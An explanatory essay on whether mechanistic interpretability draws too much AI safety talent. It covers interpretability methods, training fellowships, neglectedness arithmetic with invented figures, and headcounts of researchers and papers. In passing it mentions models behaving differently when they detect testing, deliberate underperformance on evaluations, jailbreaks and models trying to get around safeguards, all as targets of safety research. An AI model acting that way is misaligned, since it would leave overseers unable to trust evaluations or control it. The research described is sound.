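# Does mechanistic interpretability draw too much of the AI safety talent pool?

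## What mechanistic interpretability is and how people enter AI safety research

Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers inside a neural network to explain how the network produces its outputs. Much of this work is part of AI safety research, the wider effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The interpretability field has grown from a handful of people to a few hundred in about five years. Since 2023, critics and some of the field's leaders have argued that it attracts too many of the people who want to work on AI safety. Others reply that every branch of AI safety is short of people, and that someone who is good at interpretability may be much worse at other safety work.

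### Weights, activations and one small experiment

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network that predicts the next word in a piece of text. It has billions of weights, or parameters, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Training, not an engineer, sets their values through many small adjustments towards better predictions of the training text. The activations are the intermediate results of the model's calculation on a particular prompt, and they change with every word. Each layer of the network produces a list of these numbers for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) and passes the list on to the next layer.

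Researchers can read all of these numbers, which is more than a neuroscientist can do with a living brain. But nobody knows what the numbers mean, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on its podcast. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers understand a network's decision-making when they know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems, while other interpretability researchers try to explain individual decisions or build models that are simple enough to understand from the start.

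Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model keeps the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. A standard technique is activation patching, which Nanda explained on the podcast with this very example. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on "What sport does Michael Jordan play?" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "What sport does Babe Ruth play?" and note how strongly it favours baseball.
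3. Run the Babe Ruth question again, but at one chosen spot in the network overwrite the activations with the saved Jordan ones. Let the rest of the calculation carry on as usual.
4. Check whether the answer has moved towards basketball, then try the next spot.

The model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, so the researcher can track the difference D = logit(basketball) − logit(baseball). D is negative on the unpatched Babe Ruth question. Patching raises D if the spot carries the fact and barely changes it if the spot is irrelevant.

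The choice of prompts strongly affects which parts of the model this procedure identifies. The two questions differ only in the name, so whatever the model does to parse English, or to register that the answer should be a sport, happens in both runs and cancels out in the comparison. Pairing the question about Jordan's sport with one about his birthplace would instead identify the parts that determine which fact about him to report.

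*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) did this at scale on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. The team used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, keeping only those for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the right sport. For each component of the network, they swapped in activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and measured how far this shifted the final scores through the component's direct path to the output. Only a few components had any real effect. The interesting ones were attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and these drew mostly on the position of the last token of the athlete's name. So the model had already computed the sport by the end of the name, before it had to answer.

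To check this, the team replaced everything the model computes from layer 16 onwards at the name's last token with a simple three-way classifier built from the weights of a single attention head. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. The same classifier identified the sport correctly about 90% of the time as early as layer 6, and it still did fairly well when the input was only the name.

A changed answer can have more than one explanation, which misleads people. On 80,000 Hours, Nanda gives the example of an early, influential experiment in which David Bau's research group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model would even give train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have changed what it knew. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned out the old fact. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower in passing and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited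 model would answer Rome. Serious researchers in this field spend much of a project ruling out such alternative explanations.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and chain of thought

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one concept. For example, they run the model on a batch of harmful and harmless requests, then fit a weighted sum of the activations, w·a + b, that is high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones. Probes take very little compute to run, but they detect only the concepts researchers thought to look for.

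A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to split the model's activations into many features. Only a few features are active at once, on the assumption that any given concept is irrelevant to most text. A person or another language model must then read the passages where a feature is active and guess what it stands for.

Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so the text serves as a scratchpad, and on hard problems the answer tends to depend on it. But training does not require the text to be an accurate record of the model's reasoning, and on easy questions it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

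Researchers disagree about whether all of this counts as mechanistic interpretability, and the definition affects any count of the people in the field. Sharkey and colleagues include two approaches. One is to take a network apart and work out what the pieces do, as with sparse autoencoders, and the other is to start from a human concept and search the network for it, as with probes. Nanda also includes reading the chain of thought or simply questioning the model, though he concedes that some of his listeners would not accept even probes. The disagreement stems from different aims. Ambitious interpretability tries to reverse-engineer models in full, while pragmatic interpretability uses any method that makes measurable progress on a safety problem. A pragmatist would therefore count someone who trains probes to catch misuse as an interpretability researcher, while a purist might consider that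 person just a machine learning engineer.

### The work that competes for the same people

A person with the skills for interpretability could usually try for several other kinds of safety work:

- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided.
- Adversarial robustness tries to make models hold up against inputs that someone has designed to break them, such as the "jailbreak" prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its rules.
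- Researchers who build deliberately misaligned test models, or "model organisms", give a model a known fault, such as a hidden goal, and study how the fault arises and whether anyone can detect it.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.
- AI control designs safeguards that should work even if the model is actively trying to get around them.
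- Governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that constrain the companies building AI, and it draws on a wider range of backgrounds than the technical areas do.

People can enter AI safety research before choosing a research area. MATS, a research fellowship, has one large stream with a shared application for mentors from several organisations. Its topics include control, scalable oversight, model organisms and work on model internals. Fellows in this stream hear dozens of researchers pitch projects and spend about a week trying some out before saying which they would like.

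### The usual way in, and who does the choosing

Many people start alone. Nanda says interpretability is unusually easy to study this way. He advises beginners to pick a paper they like, reproduce its result and then try to extend it, using a free online notebook if necessary. Beginners don't need to be selected by anyone to do this. The weekend hackathons run by the non-profit Apart Research are also open to anyone, and judges only rank the results at the end.

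Short courses are the next step for a lot of people, and the organisers choose who attends. ML4Good (2026) offers free eight-day residential camps for about 20 people at a time, with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy. Applicants should already have taken a first step, such as an introductory course or substantial reading. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is longer and harder. Its ninth round began in London on 5 October 2026 and lasts five weeks, with around 30 places. ARENA staff choose participants through a form, a coding assessment and an interview. The first week is optional and covers the basics of deep learning. The second covers transformers (the design behind current language models) and interpretability, the third covers reinforcement learning, and the fourth covers evaluations, with an introduction to control. Participants spend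 the final week on a project. Interpretability is therefore the first safety topic they study, though the course devotes only part of one week to it.

ARENA's previous round had 26 in-person participants, but the programme reaches many more people because its teaching materials are free online and other courses use them. TARA, a part-time programme in the Asia-Pacific region, teaches the ARENA curriculum on 14 Saturdays, so participants can take it alongside a job or a degree.

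MATS is the best known of the mentored fellowships. Its summer 2026 round was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work full time on a research project in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent rounds got one. Applicants to MATS first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and then apply to individual streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of MATS's survey of its former fellows, describes summer 2026 as the first round with a central review of applications; until then each stream had reviewed its own. LASR Labs runs a similar programme with supervisors from Google DeepMind,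 the UK's AI Security Institute and universities, and makes offers after a skills assessment and an interview.

After a fellowship, people look for a research job or a PhD place, and employers and professors decide whom to take. Few people go through every step. MATS does not require previous experience in AI safety, and Nanda has supervised everyone from undergraduates to professors at MATS.

The order of these steps matters for the argument about talent because people first sort themselves by interest, but later can go only where a mentor or an employer has room. If interpretability mentors have 20 places between them, they will take 20 fellows whether 200 people apply or 400. More applicants then means more rejections, and more people who spent months preparing when they might have worked on something else. The cap can rise over time, since fellows become mentors and a funder who sees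 a long queue may pay for more places.

### What "too much" could mean

The talent pool in this dispute is everyone who works on AI safety or is trying to enter the field. The claim that interpretability draws too much of it could be about newcomers, who are still in training or on a first project and have no established research post. The records of training programmes can show whether interpretability's share of newcomers is large, at least among those who pass through them.

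The claim could also mean that a large share of working researchers are in interpretability. Checking this requires a headcount, preferably in full-time equivalents, so that a professor who spends one day a week on interpretability doesn't count the same as someone who works only on that.

The claim that mechanistic interpretability draws too much talent could also be meant as advice that the next person would do more good elsewhere. Counting researchers can't settle whether that is true, because it depends on how much one more researcher would add to interpretability, how much the same researcher would add to control or evaluations, and how much of their ability would carry over.

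Suppose 12 of the 20 people at a bootcamp choose an interpretability project. The share of working researchers in interpretability could still be much smaller than 60%, because the project lasts only a few days and some of the 12 will use what they learned in another field. Cody Rushing, for example, was one of Nanda's fellows at MATS and now works full time on control at Redwood Research, a non-profit. Others won't get a mentor, because places are limited.

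Even if it were just as large, the advice would not follow. A field that already has most of the people can still be the best place for one more if it has more useful work left to do or if that person is unusually suited to it. Nanda considers interpretability oversubscribed, but he told 80,000 Hours that he would be much less effective in any other field. And a field with very few people may be a poor choice for a newcomer if nobody there has time to supervise them.

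## How to judge whether a research field is crowded

People who advise newcomers to stay out of interpretability usually appeal to neglectedness, meaning how few people or resources a problem has relative to its importance. The idea is common in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money or careers would do the most good. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every field has better and worse problems to work on, and people tend to take the better ones first.
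2. Each additional researcher therefore finds somewhat less valuable work than the one before.
3. If two fields are equally important and equally hard to make progress in, the next person adds more in the one with fewer people.
4. Someone who could do equally good work in either should join the smaller field.

Most of the disagreement is over the word "equally", though the claim that returns diminish is also shakier than it looks.

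### An example with invented figures

Suppose a field with n researchers produces value V = k ln(n), where ln is the natural logarithm and k reflects how much the field matters and how easily its problems can be solved. Every doubling of the field then adds the same value, about 0.69k, whether it grows from 10 people to 20 or from 100 to 200. One more person adds about k/n, the slope of the curve. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses essentially this formula and describes 80,000 Hours' framework for ranking problems, which multiplies importance by solvability (together, k) and by neglectedness (1/n).

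Suppose, using invented figures for easy arithmetic, that interpretability has 120 people, scalable oversight has 30, and k is 120 for both. The next average researcher adds 120/120 = 1 unit of value in interpretability and 120/30 = 4 units in oversight. Interpretability is still more valuable in total, at about 574 units against 408. So someone can think very highly of a field and still advise the next person to work in another one.

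A newcomer who does the work of f average researchers adds about f × k/n. Interpretability is the better choice for this person only if its advantage in importance, multiplied by their advantage in ability, is more than four to one. If interpretability were twice as important and the newcomer were twice as good at it, the two choices would be equally good.

### Whether returns diminish this way

Using a logarithm has some basis. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many disparate problems, with research fields as the main example. If he is right, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make progress at a constant rate. New drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, having grown roughly linearly while the resources going into them grew exponentially, though he notes that a shortage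 of easy discoveries may not fully explain this.

Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail for very new fields, where returns are higher than it predicts, and for nearly finished ones, where they are lower. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. Interpretability and scalable oversight are both young. If their value grows with the square root of n, the next person's contribution falls with 1/√n, and the advantage of joining the smaller field drops from fourfold to twofold. This is only a rough correction, because Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well a count of first-rate contributors tracks progress.

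Returns might even increase for a while as a field grows. Three researchers may have nobody else to review their work or share code with, so a fourth could add more than the third did. In a competitive market, a firm whose costs fall as it grows will keep expanding until its costs stop falling. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that charities and research fields can't rely on this, because donors may never notice that a field would do better at twice the size.

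A commenter under that post objected that studies of research and development find diminishing returns across science and technology. The poster replied that the answer depends on the units. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors per year. AI safety has no accepted equivalent of the transistor count, so it is hard to say whether its returns are diminishing.

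The post's main objection is more serious. It splits k into a part that the person choosing a field can see and a part that they can't. If everyone else picks a field at random, the hidden part is no larger in big fields than in small ones, and neglectedness is a good guide. But if other people are well informed and want the same things as the newcomer, they will already have moved to wherever they add most, stopping once one more person was worth the same everywhere. In that extreme case, a newcomer can't use the size of a field to decide where to go. Such people would settle on the invented split of 120 to 30 if interpretability were four times as important as oversight.

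So it matters why a field is crowded. The post recommends looking for causes that other people neglect for reasons unrelated to impact. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he expects interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" because it is "a bit of a nerd snipe", a puzzle so absorbing that technical people drift into it, and because newer areas such as AI control have weaker teaching materials. Neither reason concerns impact, so to the extent that he is right, the crowd is poor evidence that interpretability matters more than the alternatives.

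### Fit and comparative advantage

Nanda doesn't think oversubscription alone should decide where a particular person works. He told 80,000 Hours that people who work on AI safety often give neglectedness too much weight and overestimate how easily a researcher could do equally good work in a different field. He thinks his own mindset suits interpretability, even apart from what he has learned on the job. Short feedback loops motivate him, and he finds the problems "very pretty". But he thinks someone who is more or less indifferent between fields should probably choose a more neglected one.

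Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted that anyone could be an extremely good fit for interpretability but not for control or scalable oversight, though he allowed that he might be too far from the field to see the differences. He could more easily imagine an economist suited to microeconomics but not macroeconomics. He also asked whether the 19- and 20-year-olds who come to Nanda for advice differ much in which fields suit them. Nanda replied that he had no trial data, only an intuition that the best junior researchers are far better than the decent ones. He said that some of the best are driven, smart and flexible, and could succeed almost anywhere. Others are excellent experimental scientists, a skill that helps in interpretability and control but less in much of machine learning. Some do their best work only with the quick feedback that interpretability provides.

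Suppose one of these stars is ten times as productive as the average interpretability researcher and so would add 10 units there. In oversight she would add 40 units if all of her ability carried over, but only 4 if none of her advantage over the average researcher did. A more ordinary newcomer might be 1.5 times as good as the average researcher at interpretability and average at oversight, and so would add 1.5 units in interpretability or 4 in oversight. Nanda's argument can therefore justify keeping some exceptional people in a crowded field. It is much weaker for typical applicants, who are the main subject of the complaint about crowding.

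Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, makes a stronger claim about fit, by which he means a combination of what people are really good at and what they enjoy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He thinks the difference between a great and a mediocre fit "swamps" other differences in impact between most pairs of jobs in AGI safety. In the example, this would mean that a person's productivity in the two fields commonly differs by much more than a factor of four. Ngo presents this as his opinion, in a summary of the advice he gives most often, and doesn't try to measure it.

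Newcomers have to find out which field suits them. Ngo tells them to start with hands-on work that gives fast feedback and see how quickly they make progress. This advice is sensible, but it favours interpretability, where feedback comes quickly and a beginner needs little computing power. A student might enjoy a first interpretability project and conclude that it is the right field without trying a field where the first encouraging result takes three months. Nanda warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that people can easily learn only about interpretability, decide that it is amazing and never think about any other area.

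Other people's choices matter too. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* imagines two people, Carlie and Dave, who would produce the following units of impact in two kinds of job:

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both, both should do it, for a total of 11. If each job needs only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, because 7 + 1 is more than 4 + 2. Research is Dave's comparative advantage, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and worse at it than at outreach, because moving him from outreach to research lowers the total by 3 units, while moving her lowers it by 5.

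If Dave were choosing between interpretability and scalable oversight instead of outreach and research, he would be better at interpretability but should leave it to others. Being good at interpretability is a weaker reason to join the field when the other candidates are good at it too. 80,000 Hours describes a similar situation in philosophy. Effective altruism needs more philosophical research, but it has attracted so many promising philosophers that the bar for those jobs is very high.

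This reasoning works only if people respond to one another. If Dave insists on doing outreach, Carlie should do research, where she adds 2 units instead of none. Applicants to a fellowship rarely know who else is applying or what the others would do if rejected. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests that people start with the job where they would personally have the most impact, then adjust if they learn how they compare with others, for example by asking hiring managers.

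### When mentors have no room

The formula k/n assumes that anyone can join a field, but mentors can take on only a limited number of people. Ngo calls alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) "mentorship-constrained". Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there is also a limit to how fast teams can grow.

Suppose that interpretability mentors have one place left. Ana would do 1.2 units of work in it and Ben would do 1. If Ana takes the place, she adds only 0.2 units to interpretability, the difference between her work and Ben's. Either of them would add 4 units in scalable oversight if someone there could supervise them. The table gives the total that the two produce:

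| | Ana takes the interpretability place | Ana leaves it to Ben and tries oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight has room, and Ben would go there if rejected | 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Oversight has room, but Ben would leave AI safety if rejected | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Oversight has no room, and whoever misses out leaves AI safety | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Without the limit on places, Ana would do 2.8 units more good in oversight than in interpretability. With the limit, that advantage grows to 3.8 units if Ben would leave AI safety after being rejected. It disappears if he would move to oversight instead, or if oversight is full. Ana can't work out which of these situations she is in from a count of the people in each field.

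*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* argues that whoever takes a job frees the next-best candidate for another job, where that person may be the best candidate available. But a candidate who has spent months preparing for interpretability and has no other offer may not go on to do something useful.

The displacement argument can be taken too far. In its early days 80,000 Hours told readers to consider what would have happened without them. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations hasn't necessarily saved 100 extra lives, since another surgeon might have done many of them. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, gave the idea less weight, because a skilled job often stays empty if the right candidate turns it down. He still held that people who do a job less well than their replacement would have done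 can have a negative impact, even if the job does good. A fellowship with hundreds of applicants will fill its places whatever Ana does, but a senior post with two plausible candidates might stay empty if one of them withdraws.

It doesn't follow that fewer people should apply. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people generally apply for too few things and are bad at judging which field suits them. He would be sad if someone who would be solid at interpretability but falls just short of the bar for control tried only control and failed. An extra application usually takes little time compared with six months of preparing for a single field. Ngo notes that most of the best mentors don't yet work on alignment, and he suggests that newcomers also look for supervision in a professor's lab or an internship at an AI company.

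### When one field's results help another

Results in one field can also make work in the other more valuable, which the example so far has left out. 80,000 Hours calls such roles complementary and illustrates them with events and marketing, since a good event achieves little if nobody hears about it and marketing is useless without an event to promote.

Interpretability could help other safety work in this way. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Nanda suggested to 80,000 Hours that researchers might use interpretability to detect when a model is thinking about being tested, or even to stop it from doing so, which would make evaluations more trustworthy. Ngo thinks interpretability may also help researchers find inputs on which a misaligned model would misbehave. If benefits like these were worth 3 units per newcomer, on top of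 the 1 unit each adds directly, interpretability would match oversight in the example.

However, the fact that two fields complement each other is often a better argument for adding people to the smaller one. An organisation with plenty of events and no marketing should hire a marketer next. Likewise, if interpretability researchers have produced more tools than evaluators have time to try, it is more useful to train more evaluators.

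### Neglected by whom

Nanda also wrote in 2025 that 99% of machine learning researchers neglect mechanistic interpretability. This is compatible with his view that the field is oversubscribed, because the two claims are about different groups. He told 80,000 Hours that a much larger fraction of AI researchers should work on safety in all its branches, including interpretability. But he expects too many of the people who have already decided to work on safety to choose interpretability.

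The right comparison depends on who is choosing. A professor who works on faster image generators might be willing to switch to interpretability but not to any other safety research. Switching would contribute 1 unit to safety and staying would contribute roughly nothing, so the professor should switch. A newcomer who would be equally happy and able in interpretability or oversight would contribute 1 unit in interpretability and 4 in oversight, so they should pick oversight. Researchers already in interpretability are choosing which part of it to work on. Nanda thinks that too large a fraction of them pursue ambitious interpretability, though he doesn't want that fraction to be zero.

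The value of n also depends on whom one counts. Nanda says that many academics work on interpretability with less contact with the safety community than he would like. If there are 240 of them and they work on the same problems as the original 120 people, n is 360 and the next person adds a third of a unit instead of 1. If their problems have nothing to do with safety, they shouldn't count. Oversight could have uncounted workers too. Ngo suggests that AI companies might widely adopt oversight methods to prevent hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The companies would then have a commercial reason to pay for the work, and n for oversight could be well above 30.

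### How many eggs to put in the basket

Another argument against crowding starts from the need to diversify rather than from what the next person would add. Segerie (2023), in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, says that too many junior researchers choose the field and that "not putting all your eggs in one basket" is the more robust policy, given how uncertain everyone is about what will work. He wants a more diverse range of people trying to reduce the risks from AI. Even a commenter who defended interpretability under the post as the "clear best bet" for a principled understanding of deep learning agreed, based on Segerie's figures, that people were "probably overweighting it".

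The proverb about not putting all your eggs in one basket rules out little besides putting 100% of researchers in one field. Suppose that either interpretability or oversight will make advanced AI safe, but not both, and that interpretability has a 60% chance of being the one. If value rises in proportion to the number of people, putting everyone into interpretability gives the highest expected value. Splitting people between the two is better only if each additional person in a field adds less than the last, or if one is willing to give up some expected value to avoid the worst outcomes.

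With logarithmic returns, the expected value is proportional to 0.6 ln(n₁) + 0.4 ln(n₂), where n₁ is the number of people in interpretability and n₂ the number in oversight. This is highest when 60% of people, or 90 out of 150, are in interpretability. If interpretability's chance were 80%, the invented split of 120 to 30 would be optimal. Turning the proverb into a share therefore requires a probability and a value for each field, a rough estimate of how fast returns diminish, and a complete list of fields. Segerie thinks the most promising ways to reduce the risk mostly involve governance, and adding governance to the list would reduce the share of both technical fields.

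A target for the whole workforce can also imply a very different target for newcomers. If the target stays at 60% and 50 newcomers join the current 120 people in interpretability and 30 in oversight, interpretability should have 120 of the resulting 200 people. It already has that many, so all 50 newcomers should go into oversight. If 300 arrived instead, half of them should go into interpretability. But even with the smaller intake, the 30 people in oversight would have to supervise 50 beginners, which is probably more than they could manage while doing any research of their own.

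## Counts of researchers and papers

The fullest recent headcount of AI safety workers is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post that lists organisations with a guess at the number of staff in each. McAleese estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He also labels each technical organisation with a single kind of research, and by those labels interpretability has about a fifth of the technical researchers. That fraction depends heavily on how he labelled a few large organisations. Interpretability's share of published papers is probably somewhat higher.

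### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI web-research tool, and then visited their websites. He estimated the staff at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and the people who had worked on its publications. He calls the final number "an intuitive guess". For the big AI companies, he inferred staff numbers from their research agendas and papers, and tried to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability.

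His first list had 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations that were still active. Then a reader noticed that Apart Research, the non-profit that runs hackathons, was on the list twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese said this was a mistake and replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. The corrected total is 629 FTEs, 604 of them active. (The original rows add up to 649, not 645, which is why the total fell by 16 rather than 20.)

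McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the years since 2010 and found growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. These rates are less reliable than the totals because he assumed that every organisation has had its current number of staff since the year it opened. This assumption adds 30 Google DeepMind safety researchers to the total for 2010, for example. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower than it was. His estimates of 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year, though part of that increase comes from organisations he had left out the first time.

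### Adding up the interpretability rows

Ten organisations have the interpretability label. They are a mixture of companies, non-profits and university groups:

| Organisation | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's research group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's research group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
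| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **122** |

This total and the percentages below are calculated from McAleese's rows, as he doesn't publish them himself. The 122 FTEs are 19% of the 629. Only the miscellaneous category is larger, with 200. Evaluations has 100 FTEs, and "LLM safety", which covers general work on large language models, has 87. AI control has 11, all but one at Redwood Research.

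A few changes to the rows move the share quite a lot:

| Change | Interpretability FTEs | All FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 629 | 19% |
| Leave out organisations that have closed | 122 | 604 | 20% |
| Leave out Anthropic altogether | 82 | 589 | 14% |
| Count all of Google DeepMind's 30 as interpretability | 152 | 629 | 24% |
| Include the 500 non-technical FTEs | 122 | 1,129 | 11% |

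(McAleese's uncorrected total of 645 also gives 19%, and 14% without Anthropic, or 82 of 605.)

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, matters most because it accounts for a third of the interpretability total. McAleese labels all 40 of its FTEs as interpretability researchers, but interpretability is only one of 13 safety teams there, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly catalogue of the field. The others work on areas such as control, evaluations and safeguards. If the 40 are all of Anthropic's safety researchers, McAleese has counted too many of them as interpretability researchers. If they are only the interpretability team, he has left the other teams out of the overall total. As hypothetical examples, relabelling half of the 40 would lower interpretability's share to 16%, while adding 60 people from the other teams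 would lower it to 18%.

Google DeepMind's label, by contrast, lowers interpretability's share. McAleese put its 30 FTEs under "misc", although he gave its mechanistic interpretability team as an example of the kind of team he meant to include. One reader thought the company's safety team had grown to more than 40 people. Because each organisation gets only one label, the interpretability total also omits researchers doing this work at some other organisations. Arb Research lists an interpretability team at OpenAI, which McAleese put under LLM safety. It also lists work at the UK's AI Security Institute on detecting, from a model's internals, whether the model is deliberately underperforming on a test, but the institute's 50 FTEs all count as evaluations.

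The 11% is the relevant figure if the talent pool means everyone in AI safety, including governance. It is probably a little low, because McAleese seems to have overcounted non-technical staff. He counted 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to governing very advanced AI, and expected the same problem at other broad institutes.

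### Where the recent growth has been

In McAleese's list, interpretability has a far larger share of the staff at new organisations than at older ones. It accounts for 57 of the 107 FTEs (53%) at organisations founded in 2024 or 2025, and 65 of the 522 (12%) at those founded earlier. One would expect this difference if the field were drawing in a disproportionate number of people, so it is more suggestive than the overall share.

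I would not lean on this too hard.

Goodfire and Transluce account for 44 of the 57 FTEs, so the pattern depends on the decisions of a few founders and their funders. All 57 are at organisations founded in 2024, and none of the five organisations founded in 2025 is labelled interpretability. The staff of new organisations may also be experienced researchers who moved from older ones. Founding dates also don't reflect hiring at older organisations such as the AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 and now has more staff than any other organisation on the list.

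### Researchers who are not on the list

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted the people at AI safety organisations rather than the people who work on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to such an organisation. Even for the researcher's own centre, McAleese listed 10 FTEs, while the researcher would have said 18. The researcher also thought many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. The corrected technical list has one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University.

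McAleese accepted the point about academics. He said his count would leave out, for example, someone who thinks of themselves as a language model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He also said he had listed every organisation he could find, and asked readers to send him more. He had already guessed, in a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* about a year and a half after his 2022 estimate, that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new organisations had.

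Another reader estimated the size of the gap. McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, suggesting that he had missed people in earlier counts. If that pattern holds, the reader suggested, the present total is also too low, by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time and had also changed his method. His 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, whereas the new one assumes that it had its full present staff from the first year. This change would raise the figures for early years even if he had missed nobody, so the reader's estimate is probably too high. The change does not account for any academics he missed.

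If the true total is 50% higher, at about 940, interpretability's share could be as low as 13%, if none of the uncounted researchers work on it, or as high as 46%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but Nanda's remark about academics outside the safety community suggests that many interpretability researchers are uncounted.

Attendance at the field's workshops supports him. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability was held in 2024 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, its organisers called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy in academia. The next workshop, held in 2025 at NeurIPS, another main conference, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026. That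 is about five times McAleese's 122 FTEs.

Many of the 600 presumably do other research and came because they were already at the conference. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno pitch the subject to anyone who has trained a neural network and wondered how it works. The organisers also define the field broadly. For 2025 they announced an expanded scope and, in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), invited any work that helps people understand models. So the attendance shows that interest extends well beyond the safety organisations, but it can't be converted into FTEs, and there is no comparable figure for control or scalable oversight.

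### Counting papers instead

Papers list their authors and dates, so counting them doesn't require estimating staff numbers from a website. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched company websites and a preprint server for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers and put each one in the category that fitted it best. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published their report, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*.

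Of the 80 papers, 19 (24%) were on mechanistic interpretability. Only work on improving human feedback had more, with 31. There were 10 papers on robustness, 9 on safety evaluations, 1 on model organisms and none on control. By this measure, interpretability was one of the leading companies' two main areas of published safety research.

But the companies don't publish everything, and what they hold back is unlikely to be a random sample. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, while a paper on adversarial robustness may teach attackers how to get past a defence. Interpretability's share of the papers could therefore be higher than its share of the work. Delaney and colleagues also expect interpretability to suit universities, because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to papers. A count of academic papers would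 probably have the same bias.

Arb Research covers a more recent period, from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, and the whole technical field rather than three companies. Its team collected more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, sorted them roughly with a language model, and then went through them by hand, spending about two hours on each research agenda. The final list has about 800 outputs, most of them papers. The previous year's list had about 300, but the team says it searched harder this time and the field also grew, so the increase doesn't measure the field's growth rate.

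The outputs listed under each agenda in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* add up to 772, excluding the separate lists for each company. Interpretability has 202 of them (26%), and evaluations, including attempts to make models misbehave, have 183 (24%). Sparse coding, which is mostly work on sparse autoencoders, has 44, twice the 22 for all of control.

The 26% figure is based on a broad definition of interpretability. Arb Research admits that this part of the review "isn't very conceptually clean". That part includes 12 outputs on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data and 6 on comparisons with human brains and learning. Without those, the share is 24%. A strict definition, covering only sparse coding and the reverse engineering of circuits, gives 77 outputs, or 10%.

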